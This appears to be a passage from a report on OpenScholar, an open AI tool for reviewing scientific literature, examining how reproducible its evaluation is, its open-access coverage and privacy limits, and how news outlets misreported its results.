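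Some researchers now build repeated runs into their tests. *TaxoBench* (2026), which tests how well research agents find papers and organise them into categories, reports error bars from three runs of every model. But its developers keep the reports from commercial products in a private archive because the text is proprietary. Other researchers therefore can't check the scores of the archived reports, though they can apply the public scoring code to new ones.

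Changes to a closed product can be hard to detect. In August 2026 the software developer Simon Willison tried to find out whether OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions to discourage it from using Reddit as a source, but he couldn't. The most thorough collection of leaked instructions he knew of showed no relevant change, though such a collection may be out of date. An OpenScholar user with the same suspicion could compare two revisions of the code.

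Researchers can at least see when a company withdraws a model, but they may then be unable to repeat earlier work. After OpenAI withdrew its o3 and o4-mini deep research models, no one could repeat studies that had used them through its developer service. *YourBench* (2025), which presents a tool for building custom tests of language models, included open models in its experiments partly so that later researchers could still run them if the commercial ones changed or disappeared.

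### Re-running the published evaluation

The preprint's results table is the best target for a re-run, since the journal's headline figures match it. The benchmark's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, and the preprint's appendices together give this procedure:

1. Install the benchmark under Python 3.10 and pick a dataset. Of the four new ones, only the 100 computer science questions have a correctness score.
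2. Run OpenScholar with version 2 of the datastore, ten passages per question and a temperature of 0.7.
3. Remove papers published after July 2024 from the live search results, or after September 2024 for the 108 mixed questions. The experts did their work in those months, and the team asks others to ignore later papers so that comparisons are fair.
4. Save each question and answer with the text of the cited passages.
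5. Run the citation script. It uses an open model that anyone can download, and the preprint's method skips sentences under 50 characters, which are mostly headings.
6. Convert the answers to the format that the rubric script needs, keeping the citations and excerpts in the text. Then run that script with a paid OpenAI key.
7. For the mixed questions, grade organisation, coverage and relevance with Prometheus, an open model built for marking text, using the experts' answers as references.

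Anyone who copies the commands for the last step will use different judges from the ones in the preprint. According to the preprint, the team used a version of Prometheus called BGB to score organisation and coverage, and another version for relevance, where BGB's scores were sometimes far too high. The instructions include the same warning about BGB, but the relevance command directly below it runs BGB. The command for organisation and coverage runs a third, smaller version.

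Prometheus ran at a temperature of 0.01, so its grades should hardly vary between runs, but they may still be inaccurate. On a five-point scale, it gave the same score as the human experts only about half the time for organisation and coverage, and the correlation between its scores and theirs ranged from –0.20 to 0.34 across the three qualities and two versions of OpenScholar. Most disagreements were by one point, and its average scores were close to the experts'.

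Some of the original comparison can't be repeated because the team copied Perplexity's answers from its website in 2024, and nobody outside the company can restore the product as it was then. Rerunning the rubric script on a saved answer tests only the scoring.

The expert study is also hard to repeat, although the team published its tools and results. One to three experts judged each pair of answers. The preprint reports their agreement as 0.68, or 0.70 with a looser treatment of ties, but doesn't name the statistic. A new panel could reasonably reach a different win rate on the same answers. Re-analysing the published judgements is much easier and could show, for example, whether a few generous judges account for OpenScholar-8B's narrow lead over the human answers.

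### How much the scores move

The best evidence on this comes from Ai2 itself, so it isn't independent. In *Ai2 Scholar QA*, Singh, Chang and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on OpenScholar, ran several of the same systems on the computer science test while evaluating a newer Ai2 tool. The table compares the correctness scores they reported with those in the preprint.

| System | Preprint | Singh and colleagues |
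|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 41.9 | 47.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o alone | 45.0 | 47.5 |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 51.4 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 57.7 | 53.5 |

OpenScholar-GPT-4o still comes first among these five, but its lead over PaperQA2 shrinks from 12.1 points to 2.1, and its lead over GPT-4o alone from 12.7 to 6.0. Singh and colleagues attribute the change in OpenScholar's score to variation between runs of the grading model. PaperQA2's gain may have another cause, because they gave it passages from their own newer search system. They didn't test OpenScholar-8B, so its original lead of 5.5 points over PaperQA2 remains unchecked.

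The citation scores changed even more. OpenScholar-GPT-4o fell from 39.5 to 25.9 and PaperQA2 from 48.0 to 25.3, which erased PaperQA2's clear lead. For these scores, Singh and colleagues used GPT-4o as the checker instead of the small open model and counted every sentence as a claim, so the drop is little evidence that the answers got worse.

Singh and colleagues found that, as a judge, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o gave higher scores than the August 2024 version but ranked the systems in the same order. A developer who scored a new system with the later version and compared it with the preprint's table could report an improvement that came entirely from the change of judge.

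The preprint calls its judge "GPT-4o Turbo", which doesn't identify a dated version, so it is harder to match the judge behind the published scores. The practical solution is to score every system again with one judge on the same day and leave the published scores out of the comparison. The benchmark includes sample answers from four systems, which can be scored repeatedly to measure how much the judge varies. If the same file gets 50 on one run and 54 on the next, a two-point difference between systems isn't evidence that one is better.

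### Tracing why an answer cites a paper

The librarian Aaron Tay points out in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For* that invented references are now rare in academic search tools, but it is still hard to guarantee that a real source supports the claim attached to it. An audit of OpenScholar can start by checking whether the cited sources support its claims, then work backwards through the saved files.

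The auditor first reads the cited passage to see whether it supports the sentence. If it does, the auditor then finds out when the citation was added. A citation that is in the finished answer but not in the final revision came from the citation check. In that case, the model may have written the sentence from memory or from another passage and found a matching source later. Citations look the same in the finished answer whenever they were added, so it is worth saving the draft, the feedback and each revision separately.

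A removal test gives stronger evidence. The auditor deletes the passage from the saved set and reruns the writing steps with the same seed and everything else unchanged. If the claim disappears, the passage probably supplied it. If the claim returns with a different citation or none, the model had another source or had learned it in training. Because any change to the input can change the wording, the auditor should repeat the test with several seeds and also delete an unrelated passage for comparison.

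When an important paper is missing from an answer, the saved files show which step dropped it. The reranker's raw scores should be saved separately from the citation bonus. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a new paper ranked low because the reranker scored it as irrelevant or because few people had cited it yet. The same records would explain the duplicate MathGenie entry in the answer about synthetic data by showing which search supplied each of its four passages.

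If the reranker is at fault, the user can replace it. Singh and colleagues tested eight rerankers on scientific questions, with GPT-4o rating the relevance of each passage. They scored how well each reranker ordered its top ten results, with 1 being perfect. OpenScholar's reranker scored 0.906, the lowest of the eight, and the best scored 0.927. The differences are small, but the test provides no evidence that OpenScholar's special training made its reranker better than ready-made ones. Ai2 released the test data, so others can test other rerankers on it.

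Open weights let an auditor repeat a run and change one thing at a time, but the auditor can't tell from the model's 8 billion parameters why it used one passage rather than another. Because Meta hasn't released Llama's training data, an auditor often can't find out where an unsupported claim came from either.

With a commercial service, an auditor can usually do only the first of these checks, comparing the sentence with its source. If the service doesn't show the passage it used, the auditor has to search the whole paper for it.

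### What outsiders have done with the released parts

No outside group appears to have published a full re-run of OpenScholar's evaluation, or an audit of its citations on the scale of the original study. There are also few public reports of faults. Ecosyste.ms counted four open issues in the code repository on 19 December 2024, a month after launch, when 473 people had bookmarked it and 50 had made copies to work on. The low count may mean that the code works well or that few people have tried to run all of it.

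The closest thing to a replication of the scores comes from a competitor. In *Lacuna*, Weiss, Li and colleagues (2026) graded the answers that the OpenScholar team had released for OpenScholar-GPT-4o, covering all 42 questions on machine learning and AI. OpenScholar scored 0.672 out of 1, and their own system, Lacuna, which also used GPT-4o to write its answers, scored 0.694. Part of this small gap may come from how they prepared the files. The rubric gives marks for excerpts, and they submitted OpenScholar's answers with the references but Lacuna's with the cited evidence. Lacuna scored higher for excerpts (0.826 against 0.747). It also scored slightly higher on the experts' rubric items (0.638 against 0.607).

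The score of 0.672 equals 67.2 on the preprint's scale, well above the 57.7 for all 100 questions. The smaller set may be easier, or the judge may give higher scores. Weiss and colleagues confirm that the released answers still work with the scoring method, but they didn't test whether OpenScholar would produce similar answers today.

Weiss and colleagues also tested paper search, using 597 descriptions of papers from the LitSearch benchmark. On a measure of how many of the wanted papers appear in the first ten results, a version they call OpenScholar v3 scored 0.424 and Lacuna scored 0.538. This is a useful outside check on OpenScholar's most important part, although Weiss and colleagues built Lacuna and ran the test themselves.

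Other groups have reused individual parts of OpenScholar. *SciAtlas* (2026), which presents a map of scientific knowledge for AI research tools, uses ScholarQABench's questions and metrics. *DeepScholar-Bench* runs the OpenScholar pipeline with Llama 4 Scout on its own benchmark. The second result shows that outsiders can get the code working with a newer model, but it doesn't test the published scores.

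The most ambitious reuse of OpenScholar is in biomedicine. *Medea* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from Harvard Medical School and other institutions that helps researchers look for drug targets. The agent plans an analysis, runs it on biological data, reviews the literature and then weighs the evidence. Its literature module finds papers through Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. It then screens them for relevance and uses OpenScholar to summarise them. The paper doesn't list OpenScholar's own datastore among the sources.

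In one set of tests, Medea had to choose which of five genes was the best drug target for a given disease and cell type. Using only its literature module, it declined to answer in 77.6% of cases on average (79.1% in the paper's introduction). GPT-4o alone declined in 1.8% of cases but chose the wrong gene in 49% to 80%, depending on the disease. The full agent was generally the most accurate. Sui and colleagues attribute the literature module's refusals to a shortage of papers on targets in specific cell types.

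These results support combining literature with data, and declining to answer is often better than guessing about a drug target. They don't show how good OpenScholar's summaries were, because the tests compared runs with and without the whole literature module. Replacing only OpenScholar with another summariser and giving it the same papers would measure OpenScholar's contribution.

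## Who gains access, and to which papers

OpenScholar's demo is free, so a researcher with no budget can use it as easily as one at a rich university. But OpenScholar relies mainly on open-access papers, and a large share of the literature in every field is still behind paywalls.

### Who uses the free tool

Times Higher Education reports that more than 30,000 people asked the demo nearly 90,000 questions, or about three each. Many probably tried it only once or twice, although the average could hide a small group of heavy users. In the University of Washington release, Hajishirzi says the team saw from the responses that colleagues and other scientists were actively using the system. Neither source gives the users' countries or institutions, so the figures show that people want such a tool but not whether it reaches those who can't afford a commercial one.

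Mushtaq Bilal, who predicted that a free OpenScholar could become very popular, has little commercial reason to overstate its appeal. His employer, Silvi, has its own AI literature-review tool, according to the *Nature* news report that Price quotes. In that comment, though, he did not discuss the quality of OpenScholar's answers.

No public survey seems to show how many researchers pay for commercial assistants themselves and how many have a licence through their employer. Many products have a limited free version. R Discovery, an app with a claimed user base of more than 3 million academics, is free but charges for unlimited premium access. Published tests often use paid versions. McGuire and colleagues, for example, used each provider's entry-level paid plan, and even those plans limit how much a research tool can search. Someone on a free plan may therefore get worse results than the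 tests suggest.

Evidence about researchers in poorer countries is mostly indirect. Springer Nature's *OA Report 2025* counts more than 3.1 billion downloads of the publisher's open-access content in 2025, 75% more than the year before, with particularly strong growth in lower-resourced regions. These are the publisher's own figures, and downloads aren't the same as readers, but they suggest that people in these regions use free papers when they can get them. Such readers can open and check the sources of an answer based on open papers, while a tool that draws on subscription journals may send them to a payment page.

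### Questions and papers in other languages

Free access helps less if the relevant research isn't in English. Soldaini and Lo, who built the paper collection behind the datastore, kept only full texts and abstracts that a language detector classified as English. A Brazilian health study published in Portuguese can therefore appear only through its English abstract, if it has one. The OpenScholar team published no results for questions in other languages.

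The live searches might find some of the missing work, but international catalogues have large gaps too. *Beyond openness* (2025) examined 734 Chinese journals in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. OpenAlex had 1.55 million of their 6.45 million articles, or 24%, and included fewer than half of the articles in 91% of the journals. OpenScholar uses Semantic Scholar instead, whose coverage of these journals may be better or worse.

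Some commercial products, such as R Discovery, can translate papers into a reader's preferred language. This helps people read a paper but not find one that the catalogue lacks.

### Confidential questions

People tell research assistants more than they would type into a search engine. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) studied Asta, the later Ai2 assistant, in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*. They released 258,935 queries from users who had agreed to share their data between February and August 2025. Some users pasted in whole paragraphs from drafts. One asked why certain bacterial strains caused a stronger immune response and added "Discuss my results". Another wanted a cheap way to make rapid antigen tests.

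Before the release, Haddad and colleagues removed user identifiers and the less than 1% of queries that a language model flagged as containing personal information. Such a filter can catch a name or an email address, but it can't recognize a description of an unpublished discovery. A researcher who plans to apply for a patent should keep the idea out of any shared dataset, even an anonymous one.

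Self-hosting can keep questions private, but only with the right settings. By default, the live searches send the question, or keywords from it, to outside services, and OpenScholar-GPT-4o also sends the question to OpenAI. To prevent this, an organisation has to run OpenScholar-8B on machines it controls, search only its local copy of the datastore and turn off both live searches. It then has to add recent papers itself.

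A compromise is to run the live searches on a broad version of the question and save the results. A laboratory could search publicly for work on bacterial cell walls and immunity, add those papers to the private copy, and then ask its specific question there. This would reveal the general topic to the outside services but not the finding.

Self-hosting requires hardware that can cost more than the answers themselves, and skills that many research groups don't have. Someone has to connect the models to the index, keep the software secure, and decide who can read the logs, which may include every question users ask. Reliability also matters, since in Asta only 10% of new users who hit an error came back, compared with 53% of those whose first query worked.

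A private copy therefore mainly benefits companies and universities that already have technical staff. A small college is more likely to depend on the public demo, which gives it no control over where its questions go.

### How much of the datastore is full text

The figure of 45 million open-access papers gives the impression that OpenScholar can search 45 million complete texts. The real number is probably about a quarter of that. Soldaini and Lo give a breakdown for version 2 of the collection, which the OpenScholar team used in its tests:

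| Type of document | Number | Share of documents | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 8.3 million | 21% | 4,400 |
| Title and abstract only | 30.7 million | 79% | 190 |

They give no such breakdown for version 3, the one with 45 million papers, but the number of passages allows an estimate. A full text of 4,400 words fills about 18 blocks of 250 words, while most abstracts fit in one. The 234 million passages work out to 5.2 per paper, so if *f* is the share of papers with full text,

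$$18f + (1 - f) = 5.2$$

which gives *f* ≈ 0.25, or roughly 11 million papers. Papers in version 3 may have a different average length, so this is only a rough figure. Still, 45 million full texts of that length would produce about 800 million passages.

Some of the abstracts probably belong to paywalled papers, although Soldaini and Lo describe the whole collection as open access. They took the abstracts from Semantic Scholar's general catalogue, and none of the filters they list requires a paper to be free to read. The live searches add more abstracts of paywalled papers.

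An abstract usually gives the main finding but leaves out most of the method, the smaller results and the caveats. If a question is about the dose in one arm of a trial, OpenScholar may find the right paper but lack the answer. The answer can be missing for open papers too, since Soldaini and Lo removed all tables and figures from the full texts. They also excluded everything published before 1970, because scans of older papers often contain errors that software can't repair.

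### Which fields lose most

About 45% of science and engineering articles from 2022 required a subscription or payment, according to the US government statistical report *Open-Access Publishing in a Global Context*, from NCSES. The share varies by field. Rogue Scholar's *Snapshot 2024* (2025) gives figures for articles, reviews, books and book chapters published in 2024. The last column, calculated from the same data, leaves out "bronze" papers, which are free to read on the publisher's website but have no clear open licence.

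| Field | Open access | Open access without bronze |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 52% | 47% |
| Health sciences | 49% | 44% |
| Social sciences | 41% | 34% |
| Physical sciences | 38% | 33% |

By this measure, the physical sciences lose the most. But the category is broad, and physicists have long posted free preprints, so an astrophysicist probably loses much less than an engineer.

The snapshot has no separate figure for the humanities, where the losses are probably greatest for older work. *Science & Engineering Indicators 2018*, from the National Science Board, put the open share at 25% in the arts and humanities, the lowest of any field, and 46% in economics and the social sciences. New articles are in a better position. *Open Access Uptake by Discipline*, from the publishers' association STM, reports that in 2015 authors could choose immediate open access for 39% of publications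 in the humanities and social sciences, compared with 67% in science and medicine. By 2025 the figure was about 84% for both. Research Information's *Gold OA reaches record 44pc share of global research output* (2026) reports that 44% of the articles, reviews and conference papers published worldwide in 2025 were open immediately, a record.

These newer figures don't include books, and making this year's articles open access doesn't open those from 1995. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) warns that AI-written reviews tend to leave out books, chapters and older literature, and calls this a "completely silent bias" because researchers can't tell from the review what is missing. A historian is therefore likely to miss more relevant work than a biologist. Nobody has measured how much this harms OpenScholar's answers, since its test questions cover only four disciplines, none of them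 in the humanities or social sciences.

The losses also depend on where the authors work. NCSES reports that 39% of 2022 articles by authors in high-income countries were closed, compared with 57% in lower-middle-income countries. The figure was 69% for India and 29% for the European Union and the United Kingdom together. An answer about crop disease in India could therefore rely too heavily on European research, even if Indian scientists have published more on the subject. Low-income countries are an exception, with only 24% closed, but they publish very few articles.

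Other AI systems also cite open-access papers disproportionately, and paying for a commercial chatbot doesn't necessarily remove this bias. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that 77% to 92% of the real papers cited by ten language models were open access, compared with a typical 50% to 55% of the literature.

It is harder to say how many relevant papers a tool misses because of paywalls. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026), which describes another research system limited to open papers, estimates that such tools may miss about half of the relevant literature, depending on the field. It supports this with a 2025 study by Lau and Golder, in which AI tools found 39.5% of the relevant studies and traditional searches found 94.5%. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Systematic Reviews*, apparently an earlier version of that study, tested only Elicit and gives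 similar averages of 37.9% and 93.5%. The gap is weak evidence about access, because the earlier version's abstract doesn't attribute it to paywalls and Elicit could have missed papers for other reasons, such as how it ranks results.

### Copyright and publisher agreements

Asai and colleagues write that OpenScholar doesn't use licence-protected papers when it answers questions. They mention an ongoing debate about fair use of data in such systems and leave ways of including copyrighted papers to future work.

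A system like OpenScholar copies a paper's whole text into a datastore, passes extracts to a language model, and may show them to users. A university's subscription lets its staff read an article, but the contract may forbid bulk copying or use with AI. Free-to-read papers carry a risk too, because publishers can often withdraw free access to bronze articles, as NCSES notes. A datastore downloaded last year could still contain an article that its publisher has since put behind a paywall.

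Commercial services can negotiate with publishers. R Discovery lists Wiley, Springer Nature, Sage and Taylor & Francis among its partners, although its App Store description doesn't specify whether they supply full texts or what the app's AI may do with them. Services can also use the access a reader already has. According to the UBC Wiki, Elicit's browser extension retrieves full texts through the user's institution, and even without institutional access it retrieves about 30% more papers than Elicit alone.

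OpenScholar's openness makes it harder to reach an agreement with publishers. A publisher might license its articles to a service that displays short extracts, but it is unlikely to license them for a datastore that anyone can download and pass on. Ai2 could keep licensed papers in a separate, private index for its demo, but outsiders could then no longer inspect or copy everything behind an answer. A university with its own copy of OpenScholar could add subscription articles for its own staff if its contracts allow it.

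### What a library login changed

The clearest evidence on the value of subscriptions comes from a test by McGuire and colleagues, a team led by Abdullah Al Kalbani of the University of Manchester. The test used a review of research on the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The reviewers had found 102 articles, published between 1968 and 2023, that contained that exact phrase. Al Kalbani's team asked AI tools to find the same articles without showing the tools the review.

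Two of the tools, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, are coding agents, which can operate a computer and its web browser. Each ran the same search twice, once without a library login and once after Al Kalbani signed in to the university's subscriptions.

| Articles found | Codex, no login | Codex, with login | Claude Code, no login | Claude Code, with login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 102 articles | 42 | 82 | 15 | 79 |
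| The 62 on Wiley's platform | 21 | 53 | 12 | 53 |
| Published before 2000 | 28% | 72% | 6% | 39% |
| Published from 2020 onward | 59% | 74% | 33% | 93% |

Most of the gain came from Wiley, which publishes the Royal Meteorological Society's journals. Two tools that had performed very differently without the login found almost the same number of articles with it, which suggests that access mattered more than the difference between the models.

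Signing in gave the tools access to subscription journals and also got them past some websites' blocks on automated requests, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from each. The American Meteorological Society, for example, makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests. Without a login, Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles, while Codex, which the site didn't block, found eight.

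The study also shows why abstracts are a poor substitute for full text. Web of Science, which searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for "Spanish plume", while Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183. OpenScholar matches passages by meaning rather than exact phrase, so it may do better with an abstract than Web of Science does, but it still can't retrieve a detail that the abstract leaves out.

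### What this means for a tool limited to open papers

McGuire and colleagues didn't test OpenScholar, so their results of 42 and 15 out of 102 articles don't show how many it would find. Unlike a coding agent, OpenScholar searches papers already in its datastore, so website blocks can't stop it from searching them. But a login wouldn't help, because it has no step that uses a reader's subscriptions. Its short list of passages also suits a focused question better than a search for every article on a topic.

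One of the review's four most important articles is the 1968 paper that first described how the Spanish plume works. The datastore starts in 1970, so it can't contain that paper, even if the paper is free to read. OpenScholar could still find the abstract through a live search, or describe the idea from a later article that cites the original.

Counting the missing articles can also overstate the harm. Of the 102 articles, 84 mention the Spanish plume only in passing, and someone who wants a short explanation could do without most of them. A missing article matters much more in a systematic review, which is supposed to find every relevant study, or when the paywalled papers disagree with the open ones.

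One review can't show how large the effect is in other subjects. More than half of these articles are on one publisher's platform, so a single subscription made an unusually large difference. In a field where most researchers post preprints, a login might add little. The team ran each search only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Even with full access, Codex missed 20 articles and Claude Code missed 23. When the team gave three tools PDFs of all 102 articles, the tools mistook 40% to 79% of the passing mentions for substantial discussions. The tools then wrote literature summaries, which two experts found mostly accurate but short on insight.

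If assistants increasingly rely on library logins, they could widen the gap between institutions. OpenScholar treats researchers the same whether or not they have subscriptions, but it does so by leaving out full texts that subscribers could have read.

Before adopting OpenScholar, a library can check how well its datastore covers the library's subjects. It could take a few recent reviews by its researchers and look up the references in the datastore, where each document has a Semantic Scholar ID and a label that distinguishes full texts from abstracts. The check needs no language model and would show which departments could rely on the open collection and which would still need a subscription search.

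## How news reports compare with the study

The *Nature* article drew coverage in Britain, the United States, India, China and Japan. Most reports give the main percentages correctly, but several misdescribe OpenScholar or leave out what the team compared it with. Someone who relied on these reports could expect OpenScholar to beat today's ChatGPT and never make mistakes.

### What each outlet emphasised

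Much of the wording in the news reports came from two press releases. *Nature*'s press office summarised the results for journalists in one, available as Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026). The other, the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research* (2026), added quotations from Asai and Hajishirzi.

*Nature*'s own news story, which Price excerpts, described OpenScholar as competing with large companies, under a headline that begins "AI Tool Beats Giant LLMs". *OpenScholar Beats ChatGPT In Scientific Citation Accuracy*, from India's Open Source For You, described the same competition but also discussed transparency, calling OpenScholar a credible alternative to "black-box" AI. *Science*'s headline also called the program "open-source" and said it can answer science questions "better than humans".

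Times Higher Education, in Britain, stressed cost and the comparison with doctoral students. It promised "cheap research round-ups" and reliable summaries for less than a penny. It also wrote that the price allows scholars "thousands of searches every month", but didn't give a budget. The phrase may come from the preprint's only monthly allowance, which is for Perplexity Pro. Bordoloi (2026), writing on the Indian site Sify, played up the contest with students in the title, *PhD Students, Pack Your Bags*, but called the system an opportunity in the text.

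Zhang (张, 2026) followed the press release closely in *引文幻觉大幅下降的AI模型诞生 准确率与人类专家相近* ("AI model created with far fewer citation hallucinations and accuracy close to that of human experts"), an article for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. An editor's note compares finding useful papers to fishing for pearls. In this comparison, general models such as GPT are nets with too wide a mesh, which also bring up plastic beads, while OpenScholar is a net made for these waters that all scientists can help improve.

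Nature Asia published a Japanese translation of the press release, *コンピューターサイエンス:人工知能を活用した科学文献のレビューの改善* (2026). Japan's National Institute for Environmental Studies (NIES) posted a short notice, *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research* (2026), with a Japanese headline about expert-level citation accuracy. The French scientific information institute INIST had earlier reposted part of the launch announcement as Asai's *Ai2 OpenScholar* (2024). There seems to have been little or no press coverage in Spanish, German or Korean.

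*Nature* quoted Bilal, a researcher from outside the team, on how popular a free tool could become. *Science* quoted another outside researcher, Min-Yen Kan, a computer scientist in Singapore, who thought it important to publish such open-source research because others can replicate it. Neither quoted remark is about whether OpenScholar's answers are correct. According to WING, the group Kan leads, the *Science* report also included a warning that relying too much on summaries can erode researchers' skills and hide nuance.

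Times Higher Education, Open Source For You and Zhang quoted no outside researcher. In the comments below the Times Higher Education article, readers raised some doubts that the article left out. One doubted that AI can interpret and conjecture, and another compared the tool to an essay mill, saying it imitates the results of learning when no learning has taken place.

### Quotations that changed meaning

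Open Source For You used the same quotations as the university's release, but three of them mean something different in its article. Asai's complaint about irrelevant papers and random blog posts referred to the team's early experiment with Google's search data. The article omitted that context, so readers could think Asai was describing ChatGPT, or even OpenScholar.

In the release, Hajishirzi said the big question is whether people can trust AI's answers. She was talking about AI in general, including her own system, but Open Source For You presented the remark as a concern about general-purpose AI.

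The third change involves only punctuation and a missing "and". Asai said that many scientists were using OpenScholar and that others were building on the research because it was open source. In the Indian version, scientists use OpenScholar *because* it is open source. Asai offered no evidence for that, and a free website would probably attract users whatever its licence.

### "Trained on 45 million papers"

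Open Source For You wrote that the team trained the model "exclusively" on 45 million open-access papers. Those papers make up the datastore that the system searches. Asai and colleagues trained OpenScholar-8B on a far smaller set of examples, about half of them from outside science.

Times Higher Education contrasted OpenScholar with "other LLMs trained on the entire internet". But the team built OpenScholar-8B from Meta's Llama, so its training background is much the same as theirs. The article also said the collection of papers was designed to create a "self-feedback loop", but the loop is a separate part of the system.

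The mistake is partly right, because the team did use papers from the collection to train the retriever and to generate practice questions for the language model. But a person who downloads only the language model doesn't get the 45 million papers. Without the search, the model has to cite from memory, as GPT-4o did in the team's test.

The university's press release correctly describes the collection as papers for OpenScholar to "pull from", and WING and Zhang also describe it correctly. The release can still mislead readers about the results, because it calls the 45 million papers "up-to-date", while the preprint's tests used the older edition, which ends in January 2023.

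Such errors can grow when one news site summarizes another. Times Higher Education wrote that the model was "based on" a corpus of 45 million papers. The financial news site AllMind changed this to "trained on" in *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’, funds Nature study*, an apparently automated summary of that article. The "funds" in the title is presumably a slip for "finds".

### A test mistaken for a model

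ScholarQABench is the team's set of test questions, but Times Higher Education described it as a "spin-off version" of OpenScholar and reported that experts preferred its answers 70% of the time. The 70% figure is for OpenScholar-GPT-4o. AllMind made the same mistake, calling ScholarQABench a "variant".

This error hides the most important qualification of the result: the system that clearly beat the human experts uses a proprietary OpenAI model to write its answers. A reader would conclude instead that two open models from the same team had beaten the experts. The university's release explains the use of the OpenAI model, and so does Turner, who gives 51% as the main result and 70% for the version built on GPT-4o.

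Other reports combined the results for the two versions into a single range. The press release gives "around 50% to 70%", and Bordoloi wrote "51% to 70%". This looks like uncertainty about one system, but the two ends of the range are results for different systems. The press release also says OpenScholar's answers were "more helpful" that often, but the percentages are how often the judges preferred its answers overall, and they rated usefulness separately.

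The Chinese report also has a translation problem. The press release compares OpenScholar with "expert annotators", the scientists who wrote the reference answers. Zhang translated this as 专家注释器, whose last character normally refers to a device, so Chinese readers may think that OpenScholar beat another piece of software. The Japanese translation refers to people.

### "Beats ChatGPT"

The team tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o without letting it search. ChatGPT, the product most readers know, can now search the web before it answers. The university's release at least notes that experts chose answers from GPT-4o "on its own" 32% of the time. Open Source For You listed ChatGPT and GPT-4o as separate systems that OpenScholar had beaten, and mentioned neither the lack of search nor the model's age.

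It also wrote that OpenScholar had outperformed Perplexity in citation accuracy and usefulness. The preprint supports neither claim, because the team couldn't score Perplexity's citations and the expert judges never saw its answers. Perplexity did score lower on the automatic correctness test, but that test didn't measure citation accuracy or usefulness.

The university also overstated the results when it wrote that "OpenScholar outperformed all the systems it was tested against". PaperQA2 had better citation scores than OpenScholar-8B on some of the question sets, and GPT-4o scored slightly higher for correctness when it could search the same papers.

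*Nature*'s news story was more careful than its headline. It reported that companies had added deep research tools to their models since the preprint, and that these had greatly improved accuracy. In May 2026, Turner named systems that the team had not tested, including GPT-5.5 with extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Deep Research. He added that, in his experience, the newest models invented far fewer references than GPT-4o. This is one person's impression, but it concerns models that readers could have chosen at the time.

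### "Outperforms PhDs"

Bordoloi wrote that AI now does in minutes what would take years of research and weeks or months of writing. The experts in the study spent an average of 56 minutes on each answer, and Times Higher Education reported an average length of 424 words. Such an answer is closer to a careful reply to a colleague than to a dissertation's literature review.

The experts also had to work without language models. A researcher who uses current AI tools and then checks the sources might do better than either side in the test, but the team didn't try this.

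The phrase "better than humans" in *Science* is reasonably accurate for OpenScholar-GPT-4o if it refers to these short answers, but it is too strong for OpenScholar-8B, whose narrow lead could be due to chance. Open Source For You attributed the preference to answers that were "typically twice as detailed". In the preprint, OpenScholar-8B's answers were twice as long, but a longer answer can contain repetition, as the duplicate MathGenie entry showed.

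### "Hallucination-free"

Times Higher Education put this phrase in quotation marks below its headline, but nobody in the article says it. Near the end, the article quotes the authors' much milder claim of a "substantial reduction in citation hallucinations".

The preprint's figure of zero nonexistent citations means only that the cited papers exist. Asai and colleagues warn that OpenScholar's output can contain factual mistakes and unsupported statements, especially with the 8B model.

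Sify reported that OpenScholar refines its text until it is "publication-ready" and backs every claim with passages from real papers. But OpenScholar stops after a fixed number of revisions, regardless of quality, and its final check leaves unsupported claims in place. Ai2 may have encouraged such readings in 2024 by writing that the 8B model stays grounded in real papers "by construction".

A later test of other tools shows that AI summaries can be inaccurate even when their sources are real. McGuire and colleagues gave three AI tools all 102 papers on their topic, which removed any need to invent sources. Some of the summaries still contained unsupported claims or faulty quotations, or exaggerated how much researchers agreed.

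Several reports stated limits. The press release says that language models can't fully automate this work, and both Zhang and Times Higher Education included the warning. In December 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* put the need for human oversight directly below the headline, where more people will read it than in a closing paragraph. The Japanese translation tells readers to consult the original paper for more precise information. Open Source For You mentioned no limits of OpenScholar.

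### The 78–90% figure

Nearly every report repeats that GPT-4o invented 78–90% of its citations. Journalists can hardly be blamed for this, because the range is in the abstract of the peer-reviewed article. But it doesn't match the preprint's own table, which gives these shares of invented papers for models without search:

| Model | Computer science | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 94.8% |
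| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.1% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.1% | 97.6% |

The full range is therefore 79–95% for GPT-4o and 78–98% for all three models. The preprint gives the wider range in its results section. The source of the 90% figure is unclear. Combining GPT-4o's results for the two fields gives about 86%, or 9.49 invented papers out of 10.98. Ai2's launch post correctly gave the biomedical result as "more than 90%".

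Times Higher Education printed both ranges a few lines apart without explaining the difference, though an attentive reader could have noticed that something was wrong. The error makes GPT-4o look slightly better than it was, so correcting it would strengthen the team's point.

The press release's wording is also ambiguous. It says that GPT-4o hallucinated citations "78–90% of the time", which could mean that 10–22% of its answers had no invented citations. The table's percentages refer to cited papers, not answers. An average computer science answer cited about six papers, of which four or five didn't exist, so the share of answers with at least one invented citation could be even higher than those percentages. The university's release is clearer, saying that GPT-4o fabricated 78–90% of its research citations.

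### Questions to ask about a report on an AI research tool

- Which version of the tool produced the result, and does that version depend on another company's model?
- Which rival models did the researchers test, from what date, and could those models search?
- Is the advertised number of papers the training data or the collection that the tool searches?
- Does "accurate citations" mean that the papers exist or that they support the claims?
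- What does each percentage count: answers, citations or judges' preferences?
- How much time did the human experts have, and which tools could they use?
- Does anyone outside the team comment on the accuracy of the answers, and does that person work for a competitor?

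## Choosing between OpenScholar, later open tools and commercial services

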